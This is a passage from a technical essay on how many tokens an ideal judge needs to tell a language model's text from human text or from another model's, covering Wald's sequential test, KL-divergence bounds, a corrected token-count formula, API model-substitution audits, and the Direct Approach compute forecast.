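The results led to a dispute about what "human level" should mean. The Direct Approach's author argued that the better standard is the loss at which a human judge can no longer reliably tell a long generated text from a real one, because people build language models to write, and a model that loses track of its argument over several pages is not at human level, however well it predicts single tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues replied that they had meant to compare people and models on the models' training task. Another participant pointed out that the log-probability of a long text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities,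 so models would also beat people at predicting long texts. If the standard is instead to reproduce whatever people write, people meet it by definition and no machine can exceed it.

In 2022, small models could already predict text as well as a typical person, at a loss well above the floor. Matching human text exactly would mean reaching the floor, which no finite amount of compute achieves on the fitted curve. The Direct Approach therefore requires only that a judge be unable to tell model text from human text over a certain length.

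Even a human writer would not match human text as a whole. Someone who never writes in Portuguese gives Portuguese texts zero probability, so the KL divergence of that person's writing from a corpus that includes some Portuguese is infinite. Similarly, a model that almost never makes typing errors is farther from human text than an otherwise identical model that makes them as often as people do.

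## How many tokens an ideal judge needs to tell a model's text from human text

The smaller a model's KL divergence from human text, the more a judge has to read to tell the two apart. Suppose an ideal judge reads a text one token at a time to decide whether a human or model A wrote it. The judge knows exactly how probable each next token is under both sources and weighs the evidence by Bayes' rule. Real judges know much less and need more text. An ideal judge who accepts being wrong 10% of the time needs, on average, about 18 tokens of human text to rule out model A and about 12 to rule out model B.

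### The sequential test

Before reading anything, the judge considers the two sources equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each token then multiplies the odds by its human probability divided by its probability under the model. In logarithms, the judge adds up log-ratios. The probabilities below are invented:

| Token | Human probability | Model probability | Log-ratio | Sum so far | Odds that a human wrote it |
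|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| rained | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 2 to 1 |
| today | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.223 | 0.470 | 1.6 to 1 |

The judge needs the probabilities that both the model and the human source assign to the text. As Mudumbai and Bell point out in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024), a low loss under one model does not show that this model wrote the text. For example, a coin model that predicts 60% heads has an average loss of 0.673 nats per toss on its own tosses, but only 0.511 on a long unbroken run of heads, which it would almost never produce.

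If a human wrote the text, the average log-ratio per token is KL(human‖model) by definition, so the judge's sum rises on average by 0.100 nats per token for A and 0.143 for B. Individual log-ratios vary a lot, so the sum can fall for a while.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test with two thresholds for deciding when to stop. For an error rate of α, the judge answers "human" once the odds reach (1 − α)/α and "model" once they fall to α/(1 − α), and otherwise reads another token. With an error rate of 10%, the thresholds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, which correspond to sums of 2.197 and −2.197.

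Suppose the sum lands exactly on a threshold when the judge stops. On human text, it ends at 2.197 nine times out of ten and at −2.197 the other time, so its average at stopping is

0.9 · 2.197 − 0.1 · 2.197 = 1.758 nats

The last step is Wald's equation, which Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, proves for independent draws from one distribution. The average sum at stopping equals the average number of draws times the average of a single draw. This holds because the judge decides whether to continue before seeing the next token, so the decision can't favor tokens with high log-ratios. Dividing by the drift gives the number of tokens:

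expected tokens = [(1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/α) + α · ln(α/(1 − α))] / KL(human‖model)

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023), the report that sets out the Direct Approach, uses the same test to relate a model's loss to the length of text over which the model can pass for human.

| Error rate | Evidence needed, nats | Tokens for A | Tokens for B |
|---|---|---|---|
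| 10% | 1.76 | 18 | 12 |
| 5% | 2.65 | 27 | 19 |
| 1% | 4.50 | 45 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 6.89 | 69 | 48 |

Cutting the judge's error rate from 10% to 1% takes only about 2.6 times as much text. These token counts are averages, and the number needed varies widely from text to text. If each token provides only a little evidence, the standard deviation for A at a 10% error rate is about 13 tokens.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as those of Wald's method, the sequential probability ratio test, needs fewer observations on average. Coad shows that the formula is a lower bound for every test on independent draws. The numerator helps explain why. It is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. The judge's verdict behaves like these coins because it is "human" for 90% of human texts and 10% of the model's.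 Since the verdict depends only on the text, it can't separate the two sources better than the text does, so the judge must read at least 1.76 nats' worth of text on average.

A judge can also run the test as a series of bets. The judge starts with one unit of capital and repeatedly divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their human probabilities, with payouts set by A's probabilities. The capital then always equals the judge's odds. If A wrote the text, the capital has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold. Fischer and Ramdas explain this result in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024). *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2024) adapts the idea for judges who don't know the probabilities. These judges bet on the scores that a detector gives to successive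 texts from one source, and declare the source a language model once their capital is large enough.

### One over the reducible loss

The numerator of the formula depends only on the error rate, and the denominator equals the reducible loss if the entropy floor is right. Halving the reducible loss halves the average evidence per token, so the judge needs twice as many tokens. From B to A, the reducible loss shrinks by a factor of 1.43, so the number of tokens needed grows by the same factor.

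In many statistical problems, the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference the researcher is looking for. This agrees with the rule that the judge's sample size grows with the inverse of the KL divergence, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference in probability. To tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 52% of the time, the judge needs about 2,200 tosses of the fair coin. At 51%, the difference is half as large and the KL divergence is a quarter as large, so the judge needs about 8,800 tosses.

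The effect of a loss gap on the number of tokens the judge needs therefore depends on the size of the reducible loss. A gap of 0.043 nats raises the number from 3.2 to 3.5 if the reducible loss falls from 0.543 to 0.500, from 12 for B to 18 for A, and from 33 to 176 if the reducible loss falls from 0.053 to 0.010.

The number of tokens the judge needs depends on the floor, which cancels out in the loss gap. If the true floor is 1.65 instead of 1.70, A's KL divergence is 0.150 and the judge needs 12 tokens, not 18. If we instead use the reducible loss of 0.063 from the refitted scaling law, the judge needs 28.

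### A fixed number of tokens

If a judge can't ask for more text and must name the likelier source after reading exactly n tokens, their accuracy depends on the total variation distance between the sources. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two sources assign to any set of n-token texts. It runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no overlap. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the standard result that the best judge's error rates on human text and on model text add up to 1 minus this distance. If both sources are equally likely, the best judge's accuracy is therefore 1/2 plus half the distance.

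Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance by the square root of half the KL divergence. By the chain rule, the KL divergence of n tokens is n times the average per token, so

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 · √(n · KL/2)

After five tokens, the square root is √(0.5/2) = 0.5 for A, so no judge can be right more than 75% of the time. For B the limit is 80%. To be right 90% of the time, a judge needs at least 13 tokens for A and 9 for B.

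Pinsker's inequality gives no information once the total KL divergence reaches 2 nats, which happens at 20 tokens for A. For longer texts, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by √(1 − e^(−KL)) and so always keeps it below 1. The last column below estimates the judge's actual accuracy, assuming that each token carries little evidence and that the judge's sum is roughly normally distributed.

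| Tokens read | Limit for A, Pinsker | Limit for A, Bretagnolle–Huber | Estimated accuracy for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 81% | 69% |
| 10 | 85% | 90% | 76% |
| 20 | none | 96.5% | 84% |
| 40 | none | 99.5% | 92% |

Under the same assumption, a judge who must choose the text length in advance needs about 33 tokens to be right 90% of the time. The sequential judge averages 18 because they stop early when the evidence is clear.

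These limits bear on a dispute about whether anyone can detect AI-generated text. Researchers had argued that detection is impossible if the total variation distance is small. At a distance of 0.1, even the best judge of a single text is right only 55% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a judge can often collect several texts from the same source, such as the posts of one social media account. As the number of texts grows, the distance between collections from the two sources approaches 1 and the judge's error rate falls exponentially. With enough text, detection fails only if the sources are identical, but a very small distance can require more text than an account contains.

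### If the model wrote the text

The sequential counts above are for text written by humans. If A wrote the text, the judge's sum drifts down toward the "model" threshold at a rate of KL(A‖human), the average of ln(A(w)/p(w)) over text that A writes. The formula is the same except that this divergence goes in the denominator. A developer can't calculate KL(A‖human) from the loss, which uses only A's probabilities for human text, because the divergence also depends on the human probabilities for A's text, and nobody knows those.

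The two directions of KL divergence are nearly equal if the ratio of the model's probability to the human probability is close to 1 for every token. For a fair coin and a model that predicts 60% heads, they are 0.0204 and 0.0201 nats per toss. They can differ greatly if the model sometimes produces text that humans never write.

In the earlier example, the coin always lands heads and the model expects 90% heads. KL(coin‖model) is 0.105 nats per toss, but KL(model‖coin) is infinite. On the real coin's tosses, the judge needs 21 heads to pass the threshold of 2.197 nats. On the model's tosses, the judge can rule out the real coin at the first tail. The judge then stops after about 9 tosses on average, including the 11% of cases in which the first 21 tosses are all heads and the judge wrongly picks the real coin.

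The difference can also go the other way, as with the writer who never uses Portuguese. If 1% of human texts are in Portuguese and a model differs from humans only in never writing it, KL(human‖model) is infinite, and so is the model's expected loss on human text. But KL(model‖human) is only 0.01 nats for a whole text, and even an ideal judge who reads one complete text is right only 50.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

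In *MixCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue that ordinary training tends to produce errors in which a model writes things that people never would. A model that puts a little probability on such text has slightly less left for human text, so its loss barely rises. KL(model‖human) penalizes the same error heavily. Zhang and colleagues also consider this measure closer to evaluation by people, who read a model's output and judge it by human standards.

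They could compute the divergence in this direction only for artificial languages whose probabilities they had chosen. For real text, they added an approximation of it to the training loss and fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. People preferred text sampled directly from these models' probabilities to text sampled the same way from models trained with the ordinary loss. This suggests that the ordinary loss had left some of GPT-2's errors of this kind uncorrected, but it doesn't give a value of KL(A‖human) for a larger model.

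Pinsker's bound doesn't require KL(A‖human), because total variation distance is the same in both directions. A judge who has to decide within five tokens, and is equally likely to face either source, is right at most 75% of the time. The number of tokens a sequential test needs for text by A remains unknown, and it may change as the text gets longer if A's writing drifts away from human writing.

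### Dependence between tokens

Wald's equation requires independent draws from one distribution, but each token of a text depends on the tokens before it. Barnett and Besiroglu deal with this by treating language as a stationary and ergodic source. Stationary means that a given string of tokens is equally likely at every position. Ergodic means that the frequency of each string in a single endless text converges to that string's probability, so every endless text has the same statistics.

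For such sources, the Shannon–McMillan–Breiman theorem guarantees that if a predictor knows the true probabilities, its average loss per token over one long text approaches the source's entropy rate. Barnett and Besiroglu use a generalized version for predictors that don't know the true probabilities, whose average loss approaches the cross-entropy. The difference between the two limits is the KL divergence per token, so after n tokens of human text, the judge's sum is close to n times that divergence. Independent tokens would give the same drift, so Barnett and Besiroglu keep the formula for independent tokens.

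They acknowledge that real language is neither stationary nor ergodic. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (Dębowski, 2017) gives a simple argument against ergodicity. The keyword frequencies in a book picked at random from a library depend on its topic. "Fossil" will be common in a paleontology book and "bijection" in a mathematics book, and reading more of either book won't make the frequencies converge.

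Dębowski also cites a theorem that every stationary source is a mixture of ergodic ones, so the drift can settle at a different value for each kind of text. Suppose A's KL divergence is 0.02 nats per token on half of all texts and 0.18 on the other half. The average is still 0.100, but the judge needs 88 tokens for the first kind and 10 for the second. That averages 49 tokens, while the overall divergence implies 18.

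The theorem is also weak here because it describes what happens as a text grows without limit, and 18 tokens is about one sentence. Another argument works at any length and needs neither assumption. At each position, we subtract from the judge's sum the KL divergence between the human and model probabilities for the next token, given the text so far. On human text, the remainder changes by zero on average at every step, whatever came before, which makes it a martingale. Under mild conditions, the remainder still averages zero when the judge stops, whatever the rule for stopping. The average sum at stopping therefore equals the average total KL divergence of the positions that the judge has read.

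The judge therefore needs enough text for the total divergence to reach about 1.76 nats, even if the tokens depend on one another. Converting that total into 18 tokens assumes only that the divergence is about the same at every position.

Radvand, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2025) apply martingales to texts of fixed length in *Zero-Shot Statistical Tests for LLM-Generated Text Detection using Finite Sample Concentration Inequalities*. Their test picks whichever of two known models has the lower loss on a text. They prove that both error rates fall exponentially with length as long as the average KL divergence along the text stays above some minimum. The proof allows each token to depend on all the tokens before it, but assumes that every token probability under the models is either zero or at least a fixed minimum.

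### Texts with new discoveries

In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere (2023) accepted ergodicity as a reasonable approximation but doubted that it holds for texts containing new scientific discoveries. He also asked which texts the assumption is about, since a model's training data can't include texts people haven't written yet.

Dębowski describes an artificial source in which each symbol consists of the number of a randomly chosen yes-or-no question and its answer. There are infinitely many questions, some much more common than others, so a reader keeps learning new answers however long the text is. If the answers are random and differ from one text to another, the source isn't ergodic. If every text gives the same answers, as scientific papers all describe the same laws of nature, the source is ergodic even though new answers keep appearing. New answers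 alone therefore don't rule out applying the theorem.

The measured loss is a poor guide to papers full of discoveries, because developers measure it on existing text, in which most answers are already familiar. Each new yes-or-no answer that A can only guess adds ln 2 = 0.693 nats to its divergence, so four are enough for the judge to recognize a human paper. A's drift on such papers could be far above 0.100, and the judge would then need fewer than 18 tokens. But the judge would have to know the answers before the scientists published them, which is a lot to assume even of an ideal judge.

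### Rare but glaring tells

The formula assumes that the judge's sum lands exactly on a threshold. Sempere objects that this fails if a model's output is nearly indistinguishable from human work except for occasional clear tells, such as malformed hands in pictures or unnatural moves in chess. A single tell can take the sum far past the threshold, an excess statisticians call overshoot.

Overshoot has little effect on the error rates. Fischer and Ramdas give limits for Wald's thresholds. If the judge aims for 10% on each source, the two error rates add up to at most 20%, and neither exceeds 11.1%. To guarantee at most 10% for each, the judge can wait for odds of 10 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Without overshoot, this takes about one extra token for A.

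The assumption's effect on the count depends on which source produces the tells. The effect is small if only the model produces them. With the coin that always lands heads, for example, every tail is a tell, and the judge needs 21 of that coin's tosses, while the formula gives 17. If a model matches human text except for one impossible token in every thousand, the judge needs about 2,200 tokens of human text, while the formula gives 1,760. On the model's text, the judge stops after about 890. Sempere did not expect the assumption to introduce much error, and he was right for tells like these.

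The error can be enormous if humans do something rare that the model can't. For example, a sentence that gives the product of two 300-digit primes before the factors adds 691 nats to A's loss. Suppose human text contains one such sentence every 6,900 tokens, and A matches human text everywhere else. A's KL divergence is then 0.100 nats per token, and the formula still gives 18 tokens.

But the judge learns nothing until the first digit of a factor appears after a product. That digit supplies 2.3 nats, which is enough for the judge to decide. If it is correct, a human is ten times as likely as A to have written it, and if it is wrong, the writer wasn't human. If the sentences are scattered at random, the judge waits about 6,900 tokens on average, nearly 400 times as long as the formula implies. The other 299 digits add 689 nats to A's loss without shortening the wait.

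## How many tokens it takes to tell two models apart

An ideal judge can be asked to tell two models, A and B, apart in two ways. It can read human text to find out which model predicts it better, or read text from one of the models to find out which one wrote it. In both cases the judge adds up the log-ratios ln(A(w)/B(w)), but the number of tokens needed can be very different. If the errors of A and B are independent and the judge accepts being wrong 5% of the time, finding the better predictor takes about 350 tokens and identifying the writer takes about 11.

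### The published formula

Gundlach and colleagues use the number of tokens needed to find the better predictor as one measure of the lead that large developers have over small ones. Their judge reads human text and runs the same sequential test as before, with B in the place of the human source. At a 5% error rate, the judge stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 in favor of either model, which corresponds to a sum of 2.944 or −2.944. On human text the sum drifts by the loss gap per token, so Wald's equation gives

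expected tokens = [(1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/α) + α · ln(α/(1 − α))] / loss gap

The numerator is 2.65 nats at 5%, and dividing by 0.043 gives about 62 tokens for A and B.

Gundlach and colleagues derive the formula for independent tokens and extend it to stationary and ergodic sources, but they do not establish when real text meets these conditions. They also note that the count applies to randomly chosen text, and that a judge who tests specialized knowledge would need fewer tokens.

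The drift and the use of Wald's equation are right, but the numerator wrongly assumes that a judge who stops at odds of 19 to 1 errs only 5% of the time. Wald's thresholds guarantee this only if one of the two models generated the text, but here a human wrote it.

Suppose A wrote the text. Each token w then multiplies the odds in favor of B by B(w)/A(w), and the average of this factor is Σ A(w) · B(w)/A(w) = Σ B(w) = 1. The odds therefore behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, which grows from 1 unit to 19 at most one time in 19. If a human wrote the text, the average factor is Σ p(w) · B(w)/A(w), which can be greater than 1, so the guarantee may not hold.

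A fair coin shows how badly this can fail. Suppose A predicts 60% heads and B predicts 40%, so neither is better. Each head adds 0.405 to the sum and each tail subtracts 0.405. The judge stops once the numbers of heads and tails differ by eight, which takes 64 tosses on average. The odds then favor one model by about 26 to 1, even though the two are equally good and the judge picks each of them half the time.

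*Fading Boundaries* (2020) discusses this weakness of sequential tests in general. When neither hypothesis is true, the test doesn't reliably reveal this, and if the mismatch is large, it can need more observations on average than a fixed-length test.

### A corrected count

The correction worked out here does not appear in the paper by Gundlach and colleagues. It treats the judge's sum as a random walk whose steps have mean μ, the loss gap, and variance σ². The judge stops at h or −h. If the steps are small compared with h, the walk behaves like Brownian motion with drift, and the chance that it reaches the wrong threshold first is

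error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2μh/σ²))

Setting this equal to α gives the threshold the judge should use:

h = σ²/(2μ) · ln((1 − α)/α)

The sum ends at h with probability 1 − α and at −h with probability α, so its average at stopping is (1 − 2α) · h. Dividing by the drift μ gives

expected tokens = σ²/(2μ²) · (1 − 2α) · ln((1 − α)/α)

The published numerator simplifies to (1 − 2α) · ln((1 − α)/α), so the two formulas agree only if the variance of the log-ratio is twice the loss gap (σ² = 2μ).

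To estimate σ² for A and B, let r be the log-ratio ln(p(w)/A(w)) on human text. The average of e^(−r) is 1 because A's probabilities add up to 1. For small r, e^(−r) is about 1 − r + r²/2, so the average of r is about half the average of r². The average of r is KL(human‖A), so the variance of r is about twice that divergence, or 0.20. The same calculation gives 0.29 for B. If the two models' errors are independent, the variances add, and σ² is about 0.49.

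The judge then needs about 350 tokens and must wait for the sum to reach 16.7 nats, or odds of about 17 million to 1. A judge who stops at odds of 19 to 1 reads about 17 tokens and picks the worse model about 37% of the time. The published figure of 62 tokens is therefore not the length of either the original test or a test that is right 95% of the time.

The 37% is a rougher estimate than the 350. A typical step is about 0.7 nats, which is small compared with 16.7 but not with 2.944, so the judge often overshoots the original thresholds. Occasional tokens with very large log-ratios would make both estimates less accurate.

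As the gap shrinks, the token count also grows faster under the corrected formula than under the published one. If B improved until the gap was half as large and σ² stayed the same, the judge would need four times as many tokens, about 1,400. The published count would only double, to about 124.

It can also correct the published count downward. In an earlier example, a coin lands heads 90% of the time, while A predicts 60% and B predicts 50%. The loss gap of 0.142 nats gives a count of 19 tosses at a 5% error rate. But A gains on every head, and after three tosses it is ahead 97% of the time. The published count is too high because the variance is only 0.015, far below twice the loss gap.

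### Vuong's test

In 1989 the economist Quang Vuong published a test for comparing two models that may both be wrong. The null hypothesis is that they are equally close to the true source in KL divergence. Vuong's statistic divides the sum of the log-ratios by its standard deviation:

z = (sum of n log-ratios) / (σ · √n)

The tester estimates σ from the same log-ratios. If the models are equally close to the source, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution for large n, so a tester who declares A better when z is above 1.645 will wrongly do so about 5% of the time. Otherwise the tester reaches no verdict, an option the judge in the sequential test doesn't have. Like the loss gap, z doesn't measure how close either model is to the source.

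If errors are independent, z for A and B averages about 0.061√n after n tokens. At 62 tokens the average is 0.48, and A is ahead on about 69% of texts. A has a 95% chance of being ahead after about 720 tokens, roughly twice the average number the sequential judge uses. z has a 95% chance of exceeding 1.645 after about 2,900 tokens.

The sequential judge saves tokens by stopping early on clear cases, but it needs μ and σ² in advance to set its thresholds. Vuong's test doesn't need those values in advance, and it also avoids the entropy floor, which affects the σ² estimate of 0.49. Lowering the floor from 1.70 to 1.65 raises that estimate to 0.69 and the sequential judge's token count to about 500, although the loss gap stays the same.

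Vuong's test assumes independent observations, but neighboring tokens are not independent. If B is weak on chemistry, for example, the log-ratios will consistently favor A throughout a chemistry paper. A developer can allow for this by summing the log-ratios within each document and treating each sum as one observation.

In practice, developers can still tell which model predicts better, because they have plenty of human text to test on. If tokens were independent, a million of them would be enough to estimate the loss gap to within about 0.0007 nats, less than 2% of its size.

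### Which model wrote a text

Now suppose A or B wrote the text and the judge has to say which. Wald's thresholds work as intended because one of the candidates is the source. If A wrote the text, the sum drifts by KL(A‖B) per token, so this divergence replaces the loss gap in the denominator.

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* approximates KL(A‖B) as half of σ². If the errors are independent, σ² is 0.49, so KL(A‖B) is about 0.24 nats per token. Dividing 2.65 by this gives about 11 tokens. If B wrote the text, the denominator is KL(B‖A), which is nearly the same when the differences are small.

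Replacing σ² with 2 · KL(A‖B) in the corrected formula puts both tasks in the same terms:

tokens to find the better predictor = 2.65 · KL(A‖B) / (loss gap)²

tokens to identify the writer = 2.65 / KL(A‖B)

When two models diverge more, it takes fewer tokens to tell which one wrote a text but more tokens to tell which one predicts text better, because differences that favor neither model add noise to the second comparison. Multiplying the two counts always gives the square of the published count, 62.

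| How A and B are related | KL(A‖B), nats per token | Tokens to find the better predictor | Tokens to identify the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B makes the same errors as A, only larger | 0.004 | 6 | 700 |
| B makes A's errors plus unrelated ones | 0.043 | 62 | 62 |
| As far apart as two 9.7-billion-parameter models with different seeds | 0.13 | 190 | 20 |
| Independent errors | 0.24 | 350 | 11 |

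The loss gap is 0.043 nats per token in every row. The published formula is right in the second row, where KL(A‖B) equals the loss gap.

Independence is a strong assumption, since models trained on similar text share many errors. The third row relies instead on the 0.011 nats per byte that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues gained by pooling three models. For three equally good models, this gain is about a third of the KL divergence between any two of them, so the divergence is about 0.13 nats per token at four bytes per token. If the divergence between A and B is at least that large, the published formula gives less than a third of the tokens needed to find the better predictor.

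Real pairs of models can be much easier or harder to tell apart than A and B. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* estimates a divergence of 0.194 bits per byte between two DeepSeek base models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 16 billion. At four bytes per token, that is 0.54 nats per token, so an ideal judge would need about five tokens. The estimate for Meta's Llama 3 8B and a lightly retrained version of it is 0.010 bits per byte, so the judge would need about 90 tokens.

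These estimates rest on the link between variance and divergence, which the same paper tested on Llama 2 7B and its chat version. For each text, the researchers compared an estimate from the log-ratios of single tokens with the exact divergence computed from the models' full probabilities. The correlation was 0.89, but the estimate tended to be too high because the average log-ratio varies from one position to the next. This extra variation also makes it harder to tell which model predicts better, so the counts in the third column are probably somewhat low.

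A judge trying to identify which of two models wrote a text can compute the log-ratios by running both models on it. Unlike separating human from model text, this doesn't require the human probabilities, which are unknown. The judge also needs to know how the writer produced the text, including the prompt and any settings that change the probabilities.

A wrong assumption about these settings can make the test pick the wrong model. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2021) proves that if the mismatch between the assumed and real distributions makes the evidence favor the wrong model on average, the error rate approaches 100% as the test requires more evidence before deciding. Suppose A predicts 60% heads and B 40%, but a provider runs A with settings that lower its output to 45% heads. The judge will then tend to name B, and reading more tosses makes that error more likely.

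### Audits of model providers

Companies sell access to language models through APIs, interfaces that take a prompt and return text. The customer asks for a model by name but can't see which model answers, and a provider can save money by substituting a cheaper one. An auditor who checks for this has less information than an ideal judge, because the auditor usually doesn't know what the substitute might be, and an honest provider may use settings it hasn't disclosed.

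Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set up an audit that uses no probabilities. They sent the same prompts to an API and to a trusted copy of the model, and counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. If the API runs the same model, its answers should match trusted answers about as often as two answers from the same source match each other.

Each test used 25 prompts, with an average of 10 answers per prompt and up to 50 tokens per answer, or at most 12,500 tokens from the API. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% for models stored at lower precision or altered to watermark their output. When the researchers compared 13 different models character by character, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family. It detected a swap between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B only 75% of the time.

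In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints, each serving one provider's version of one of four Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They found that 11 endpoints differed from the weights Meta had released. On one set of prompts, a provider's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

These tests used far more text than the 11 tokens calculated for A and B, partly because many of the changes were subtler than a swap of models. Counting matches also discards most of the information in the text, and the test has to catch any difference instead of deciding between two known candidates.

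#### Choosing better prompts

An auditor can get more information from each token by choosing prompts on which a small change in the model has a large effect. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts on which two tokens are tied for most probable. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to its minimum. The model then alternates between the tied tokens, but even a slight change to its parameters can break the tie and make it always output the same one.

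If the original model chooses each of two tokens half the time and the changed model always chooses the same one, each answer from the changed model provides ln 2 = 0.693 nats of evidence. After five such answers, an ideal judge's odds in favor of the changed model would exceed 19 to 1.

Chauvin and colleagues recorded 50 one-token answers to each of five such prompts, and later checked for changes with three new answers to each, or 15 tokens in all. They tested the method on slightly altered versions of nine open models. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, was about 90%. At the prices they assumed, hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. Gao and colleagues' test, run at zero temperature, had an AUC of only 61% at a similar cost and needed $67 a year to reach 88%.

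They then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of these, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model went to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method doesn't work on every endpoint. In a separate search of 131, they found suitable prompts for at most 78%.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, instead asked 165 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models tend to favor certain answers, and which ones they favor differs from model to model. Qwen3-Max, for example, answered 42 every time. Bruckner used 10 such tasks in four languages and compared how often each answer came up. With all 40 combinations of task and language and about 15 answers to each, the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted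 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 one-token answers, both error rates were 10.6%.

How many answers an auditor needs depends on the pair of models, so a fixed number wastes queries on easy pairs and is too small for hard ones. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, therefore run a small pilot with known models. They also ask for random numbers and strings, and measure how quickly the error, defined as 1 minus the AUC, falls over the first four queries. Assuming that it keeps falling exponentially, they calculate how many queries will bring it below a target:

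queries = (a − ln(target error)) / rate

Here a is the intercept of the line fitted to the logarithm of the error. The rate serves much the same purpose as KL(A‖B) does for the ideal judge, except that the auditor estimates it from samples. Choosing the number of queries separately for each pair met the target for 87% of pairs, compared with 73% for a fixed rule with the same total budget.

#### Partial substitution

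A provider can also make substitution harder to detect by replacing only some of the answers. The auditor can then no longer add up evidence over all the answers as if one model wrote them all. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that the number of queries needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share replaced, as long as individual answers from the substitute look unusual often enough.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) therefore judges each answer separately, using the probabilities of the model that the provider claims to run. It first fits a single temperature to the whole batch, because an honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together. It then takes the difference between each answer's total loss and the loss the model would have on its own writing, and divides that difference by its standard deviation. Finally, it counts the answers whose loss is still more than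 three standard deviations too high.

The table gives detection rates when a provider replaces 10% of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B. Short answers have at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Substitute | Short, 200 requests | Short, 400 requests | Long, 200 requests | Long, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
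| Qwen3.6-27B, third-party provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's own platform | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

Models from other families are easy to detect, and the previous release of the same model is the hardest. The last row also shows that more requests don't always help. This method detects only answers that are too improbable under the claimed model, so it can miss a substitute whose answers have typical probabilities under that model, however many answers the auditor collects.

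With short answers and 200 requests, an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues never detected the 10% substitution. This is partly because Mei and colleagues required every test to tolerate a wide range of honest settings, which raises the threshold for an alarm.

Tests without this allowance often flag providers that are running the right model. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model, and 10 pairs differed more than the closest 5% of comparisons between different models. Zhang, Zhang and Qin flagged 14 of 15 such pairs, which they attribute to differences in numerical precision and in the low-level code that runs the models. With their allowance for honest settings, Mei and colleagues kept false alarms at or below 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. But they still flagged one provider, which openly adds its own instructions to every prompt, in 79% of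 audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

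## The Direct Approach: from distinguishability to a training-compute forecast

If a judge needs more text to identify a model than a scientific paper contains, the model can write papers that pass for human work. Barnett and Besiroglu use this idea to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI. In their method, the Direct Approach, they choose a length of text, calculate how low a model's reducible loss must be for its writing to pass as human over that length, and use a scaling law to find the compute needed to reach that loss. They offered it as an alternative to Bio Anchors, a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the compute from comparisons with the human brain and other biological processes.

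The argument has four premises:

1. A model whose work nobody can tell from an expert's is at least as competent as the expert.
2. AI that can write scientific papers as well as scientists do would transform the economy.
3. The scaling law holds for far more compute than researchers have tested.
4. Human judges need a constant multiple of the tokens that an ideal judge needs.

### Indistinguishability and competence

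Barnett and Besiroglu reason that if no judge can tell a model's work from experts' work, the model is at least as competent as the experts, because a judge could use any flaws found only in the model's work to tell the two apart. For example, if a model writes long new programs that no judge can tell from those on the code-sharing site GitHub, even by checking whether they compile, it can program in at least a functional sense. Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game relies on the same idea.

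A model can be competent at a task even if a judge can tell its output from a human's. A Go program, for example, can beat every human and still be easy to recognize by its moves. Fooling the judge is therefore sufficient for competence but not necessary, so the compute needed to fool the judge is an upper bound on the compute needed for competence.

Barnett and Besiroglu measure how well a model imitates people by its k-performance, the average number of samples from the model that a given judge needs to reliably distinguish its work from a human expert's. A sample is one move in chess and one token in text. Their example is a chess program with a k-performance of 250 relative to a grandmaster. Most games end well before move 250, so the grandmaster usually can't identify the program within one game, and the program probably plays at grandmaster strength or better.

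The definition counts text that the model writes, so it depends on KL(model‖human), which the loss doesn't give. The Direct Approach uses KL(human‖model) instead, which is safe only if the two divergences are nearly equal.

### Scientific papers as the task

The method needs a task that would transform the economy if AI could do it cheaply. Epoch AI, the research organization that published the method, chose scientific research and used writing papers as a proxy for it.

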